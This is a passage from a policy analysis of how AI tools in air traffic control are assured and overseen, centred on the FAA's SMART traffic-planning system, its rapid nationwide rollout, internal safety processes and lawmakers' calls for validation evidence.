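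Before EASA published its proposal, the international federation of controllers' associations asked in a working paper what liability and skills controllers would have if a machine recommended actions or even compelled them to obey (IFATCA, 2025). Speech tools don't give orders, so the worry about compulsion doesn't apply to them, but the question of liability does. An investigator who found a wrong level in the flight data would see from the log that the controller had let it stand, even if the controller had been dealing with an emergency at the time. A compulsory click would make the controller look even more responsible without necessarily giving them more time to check.

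Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists Amazon, Thales, CAE and Boeing, alongside the FAA, among the members of the group that helped develop the proposal. The companies know what developers can realistically test, but some of them will also have to comply with the rules. The list is incomplete, so it doesn't show whether the group included controllers.

Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA sets objectives for concepts such as the operational design domain, but no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet them. The same gap could affect human factors. A developer can show that controllers stopped 70 of 100 planted errors, but unless EASA or the national authority sets a pass mark, the developer and the regulator will have to negotiate one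 for each project. A small provider with one speech tool would have much less experience negotiating than a company like Thales or Boeing.

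## The United States' SMART traffic planning system

While the European Union is still drafting its rules for AI in aviation, the United States is using an AI planning tool nationwide. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) predicts where there will be more flights than airports or controllers can handle, and suggests new routes and departure times. Unlike the readback detector that MITRE studied for the FAA, SMART does not monitor radio calls, so it can't catch individual mistakes. But controllers should make fewer mistakes when they are less busy, and a wrong forecast could make them busier.

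### What SMART predicts and who acts on it

On 22 June 2026, the FAA chose the software company Air Space Intelligence to build SMART. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the award, SMART is an enhancement within a larger system called Flow Management Data and Services. That system will become the core technology of the FAA's national command centre, which balances traffic against capacity. The 12-year contract, reported at $875 million, covers both.

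SMART combines about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity hours or days later. Officials have also spoken of forecasts up to six months ahead, according to Daleo in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*.

*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes how scheduling recommendations reach control facilities. FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities concerned. Local managers there decide whether to act on them, and controllers still separate the aircraft.

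In April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that a controller would get a notice up to two hours before a conflict to change a flight's path slightly, Travel Tomorrow reports. That would have made SMART closer to a control tool, a long-range version of conflict detection.

An authority should want more evidence for SMART if it advises controllers directly than if it only supports traffic planning. Europe's rules require only a statement of compliance for traffic flow systems, but a certificate for equipment that enables separation. The FAA has no such categories for its own systems, but the same reasoning applies. If a later version of SMART sent its advice straight to controllers, an assessment of the planning tool would no longer cover it.

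### From Washington to the whole country in 50 days

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September for flights at Washington's three main airports, 91 days after announcing the contract. Less than a week before the award, the FAA's Steve Fulton had said that key functions still needed defining, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). Fulton promised a "bounded introduction", limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above.

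Duffy also promised caution, and in mid-September he called the adoption of AI "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment. The evaluation would have run until 20 December, but the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November, the fiftieth day of the evaluation.

By then, according to the FAA, SMART had helped planners find better routes for 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The total was 30 hours of flying time, from fewer than four reroutes a day. These savings are plausible, but they don't measure safety or show how often SMART's forecasts were wrong, how many recommendations managers rejected, or whether controllers became less busy.

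Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused serious trouble, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 60, or higher, because flights rerouted around the same storm are not independent tests. The trial also took place in only one region and in autumn, so it missed the winter's snow and most of the summer's thunderstorms, when traffic planners most need good forecasts.

On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from departing. According to Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026), the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That explanation fits how SMART works, and the timing of the failure alone is not evidence against that explanation.

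Testing a tool like SMART should be easier than testing a speech recogniser. The FAA records where flights go, so nobody has to transcribe anything to check a forecast of 20 aircraft in a sector. Forecasts are harder to check once managers act on them. If SMART predicts congestion and managers move flights elsewhere, the absence of congestion afterwards doesn't show whether the forecast was correct or a false alarm.

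The FAA could avoid this by running SMART for a season without acting on its output, then comparing its forecasts with the traffic that followed. It could then simulate the proposed reroutes to estimate their effect. This test would also show how SMART compares with the planners' existing methods, which can't be determined from the average of 10 minutes saved.

### Following one wrong forecast

Suppose SMART predicts that storms will block the routes west of Washington from 4 to 6 p.m. and recommends sending 20 flights through a sector further south. If the storms drift south instead, the extra flights will arrive just as the weather reduces that sector's capacity. (The figures in this example are invented.)

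If the southern sector normally receives 60 flights an hour and each stays for 15 minutes, its controllers handle 15 flights at a time. With 20 more flights in the same hour, they would handle 20 at a time. A third more flights means roughly a third more radio exchanges. Even if the controllers listened as carefully as before, they would miss about a third more readback errors, and under that much pressure they would probably listen less carefully.

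The specialists, the command centre and the local managers can each reject a recommendation. If each independently stopped half of all bad recommendations, one in eight would get through, but if the command centre and the local managers simply trusted the specialists, half would. Local managers can add an independent check when they know something the forecast leaves out, such as a controller who has gone home sick.

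After the flights have left, managers and controllers can still see a problem developing from the actual weather. Managers can hold further departures, and controllers can delay flights before they enter the sector or divide the sector between two positions. The forecast would do serious harm only if those measures were late or insufficient and an overloaded controller then missed a conflict. The worst credible effect is therefore two aircraft coming too close. A collision would also require the conflict alerts, the pilots and the aircraft's own collision avoidance equipment to fail.

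| | Wrong traffic forecast | Wrong height in a radar label |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Usually hours | Often minutes |
| Flights affected | Dozens, possibly in several sectors | The wrongly labelled flight and any nearby |
| Who can stop it | Planners, managers and controllers | Mainly the controller who gave the clearance |
| Effect on conflict detection | None, as its data are still right | It may predict the wrong path |
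| How it leads to harm | Overloaded controllers make mistakes | Software and controller both miss a conflict |

A single wrong label is more dangerous than a single wrong forecast, because it gives false data to the tools that should catch the resulting conflict. This supports a lower assurance level for SMART than for software that writes heights into the flight data.

A flaw in SMART could affect many sectors at once. The risk also depends on how the FAA uses any capacity it gains. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* lists "maximizing existing airspace capacity" among the benefits. If planners fill the spare capacity that used to absorb bad forecasts, each remaining error will cause more disruption, as will an outage during a busy day.

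### How the FAA approves its own systems

The FAA evaluates its ground systems differently from the way it certifies aircraft parts. Its Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control centres, assesses the risk of each change under internal safety rules. Separate acquisition rules govern how the agency buys and tests equipment.

The safety rules are in the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026), reissued in July, and the orders behind it. Staff must follow them. The process has five steps, which for SMART would look roughly like this:

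1. Describe the system, including its data, its models and the people who use its forecasts.
2. Identify hazards, such as an overloaded sector, out-of-date staffing data or a sudden outage.
3. Analyse how severe and how likely each hazard's effects are, given the existing protections.
4. Assess the resulting level of risk.
5. Treat the risk, for instance by limiting how many flights planners may move into one sector.

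The assessors also set measurable safety targets and plan how to check them once the system is in use. For SMART, a target might limit how often a reroute pushes a sector over its capacity.

The manual warns that a risk that is acceptable in one part of the airspace system can create an unintended risk in another, so assessors have to look beyond the part they are changing. With SMART, a reroute that relieves Washington may overload a neighbouring centre, and a trial that measured results only for Washington's flights could miss this. The manual requires assessors to consider a wrong forecast as a hazard, but it has no section on machine learning and doesn't specify how much test data is needed to show that such forecasts are rare.

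The acquisition rules require testing at each stage of a purchase. FAA guidance (2017) describes how to apply verification and validation from the first investment analysis until the system is in service. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, for example that its traffic forecasts are accurate to within a stated margin. Validation checks that it meets users' needs, which for SMART means that managers make better decisions with it than without it. A forecast could pass verification but fail validation if it arrived too late to use.

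The FAA makes a formal in-service decision before a new system enters operation. It can also require suppliers to follow the software standard DO-278A, which poses the same difficulties for trained models as in Europe.

The FAA's human-factors design standard, HF-STD-001B, dates from 2016 and covers displays, alarms and automation. It calls for automation that keeps users informed, lets them override it, and makes clear when data are missing or unreliable. For SMART, that could mean showing managers a range of likely traffic instead of one number, and marking forecasts based on old weather data. The standard treats a machine-learning tool like any other automation, so it includes no test of whether a stated 80% chance of congestion comes true 80% of the time. A supplier must follow the standard when the contract includes it, but neither the contract announcement nor the fact sheet mentions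 it.

### Guidance and rules for AI

In 2024 the FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which sets out principles and planned work but no binding requirements. It recommends introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and building on existing safety processes and industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Developers can test a fixed model before release but need to keep checking one that changes.

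SMART updates its forecasts throughout the day, but that doesn't make it learning AI, because a fixed model's forecasts also change when the weather does. The fact sheet does not specify which kinds of model SMART uses or how often its developers retrain them. If they retrain the models every month, the evidence from September may not apply to the version in use by spring.

Moving from one region to 22 centres in 50 days is hard to reconcile with the roadmap's gradual approach, although the FAA could point out that planning is a lower-risk use. The roadmap's reliance on industry standards has not yet helped much, because the main one for machine learning, ED-324 / ARP6983, is still a draft.

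The largest change since 2024 came from the White House budget office, which issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum replaced one from the year before and requires federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, obtain an independent review of an impact assessment, and train the people who operate them. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen lawmakers pointed out that the memorandum's list of high-impact uses includes "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit".

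Whether SMART counts as high-impact is debatable. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on safety. The FAA could argue that managers make the decisions and controllers keep aircraft apart. But if managers accept nearly every recommendation, SMART is in practice a principal basis for those decisions. An agency that decides a listed use is not high-impact must record that decision in writing, and the lawmakers asked to see the record.

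In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, Leeham News correspondent Vincent Bianco argues that the FAA already settled this debate when it approved ACAS X, an airborne collision avoidance system with machine-derived logic. In an emergency, the system's instructions to pilots take priority over a controller's.

ACAS X is a good precedent for approving such logic, even for a much more dangerous function than SMART's. However, its approval depended on evidence from simulations. Developers computed its responses in advance and stored them in tables, which testers could run through huge numbers of simulated encounters before any airline used the system. This precedent supports asking for similar evidence about SMART, but it is no reason to assume that such evidence exists.

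### Supporters, critics and the missing evidence

The FAA says SMART supports human decisions and does not control aircraft. Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI" (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). Even a simple model can give a wrong forecast, though the label may reassure people who worry about software acting on its own.

According to Particle News' *FAA moves forward with AI planning tool for air traffic*, Nick Daniels, who leads the controllers' union NATCA, described SMART as a tool for planning ahead, with people still responsible for keeping aircraft separated. He said this while three companies were still competing for the contract, so he was not assessing the rollout. In October the lawmakers asked whether the FAA had consulted the union, and wrote that some front-line staff had learned of the launch only days before, or not at all.

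Air Space Intelligence calls its technology "commercially proven". Since 2021, its Flyways software has suggested routes to Alaska Airlines' dispatchers, the staff who plan and follow the airline's flights. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports the airline's claim that Flyways saves tens of thousands of flying hours and about a million gallons of fuel a year. These figures do not match well, since a million gallons would correspond to about 2,100 hours at SMART's reported ratio of 80 gallons for every 10 minutes.

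Even if Flyways works well for Alaska Airlines, sceptics doubt that the approach will scale up to the whole country. One airline can move its flights to a quiet route without filling it, but a national planner could crowd the route by moving every airline's flights there, so SMART has to predict the effects of its own advice. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, also reports critics' view that SMART won't solve air traffic control's bigger problems. That may be true, but the criticism is about priorities rather than the tool's safety.

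The airlines' association praised the project in June, but the October letter cites a Politico report that airline officials did not think SMART was "ready to immediately transform flight operations".

The lawmakers' most useful questions were about evidence. They asked whether the FAA had made an in-service decision and completed a safety risk document, and whether it had skipped any steps to meet the September date. They also asked how SMART performed in severe weather or with poor data, how staff could override its recommendations, and which results would count as success in the 90-day evaluation.

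On 24 November, two weeks after the national expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had received no "substantive information" proving that SMART had been properly validated, and asked for a reply by 30 November. The FAA may have done the tests and written the documents without releasing them. But its public case for SMART consists of early savings and a description of how people review the recommendations. Neither is enough to judge how often the forecasts are wrong or how well the reviewers catch the errors.

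### An agency that oversees itself

In Europe, a national authority oversees the organisation that runs the control centres. In the United States, the FAA both runs the centres and oversees them, and its leadership has a stake in SMART's success. According to The Air Current, Administrator Bryan Bedford personally led SMART's development and saw it as central to the agency's modernisation.

The FAA uses separate internal groups to check its work. Its Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service independently supervises the Air Traffic Organization under a standing order. At the agency's technical centre, a Test Standards Board independently assesses test and evaluation work, according to FAA's *Verification and Validation*. This separation is a safeguard because the people who check the evidence did not produce it, but both groups still belong to an agency whose head wants the project to succeed.

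The severity rating may also limit the oversight office's role. The office has a specific approval role for hazards whose initial risk is high. If the Air Traffic Organization gave SMART's hazards a lower severity rating because controllers still separate the traffic, that role probably did not apply. Europe's rules for reviewing changes have a similar weakness.

Internal oversight also depends on staff being willing to report problems. The safety manual makes open reporting central to the FAA's safety culture, and the agency runs confidential reporting programs. The November letter cited reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of SMART's deployment. These reports are unproven, but if they are true, the people best placed to notice bad forecasts may not tell the FAA about them.

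House Democrats requested an audit of SMART in October. Auditors from outside the FAA could compare a sample of forecasts and recommendations, including recommendations that managers rejected, with the traffic that followed, and interview staff without their managers present. They could also check whether the safety assessment was complete before 21 September, and whether anyone revised it before the tool expanded from three airports to the whole country.
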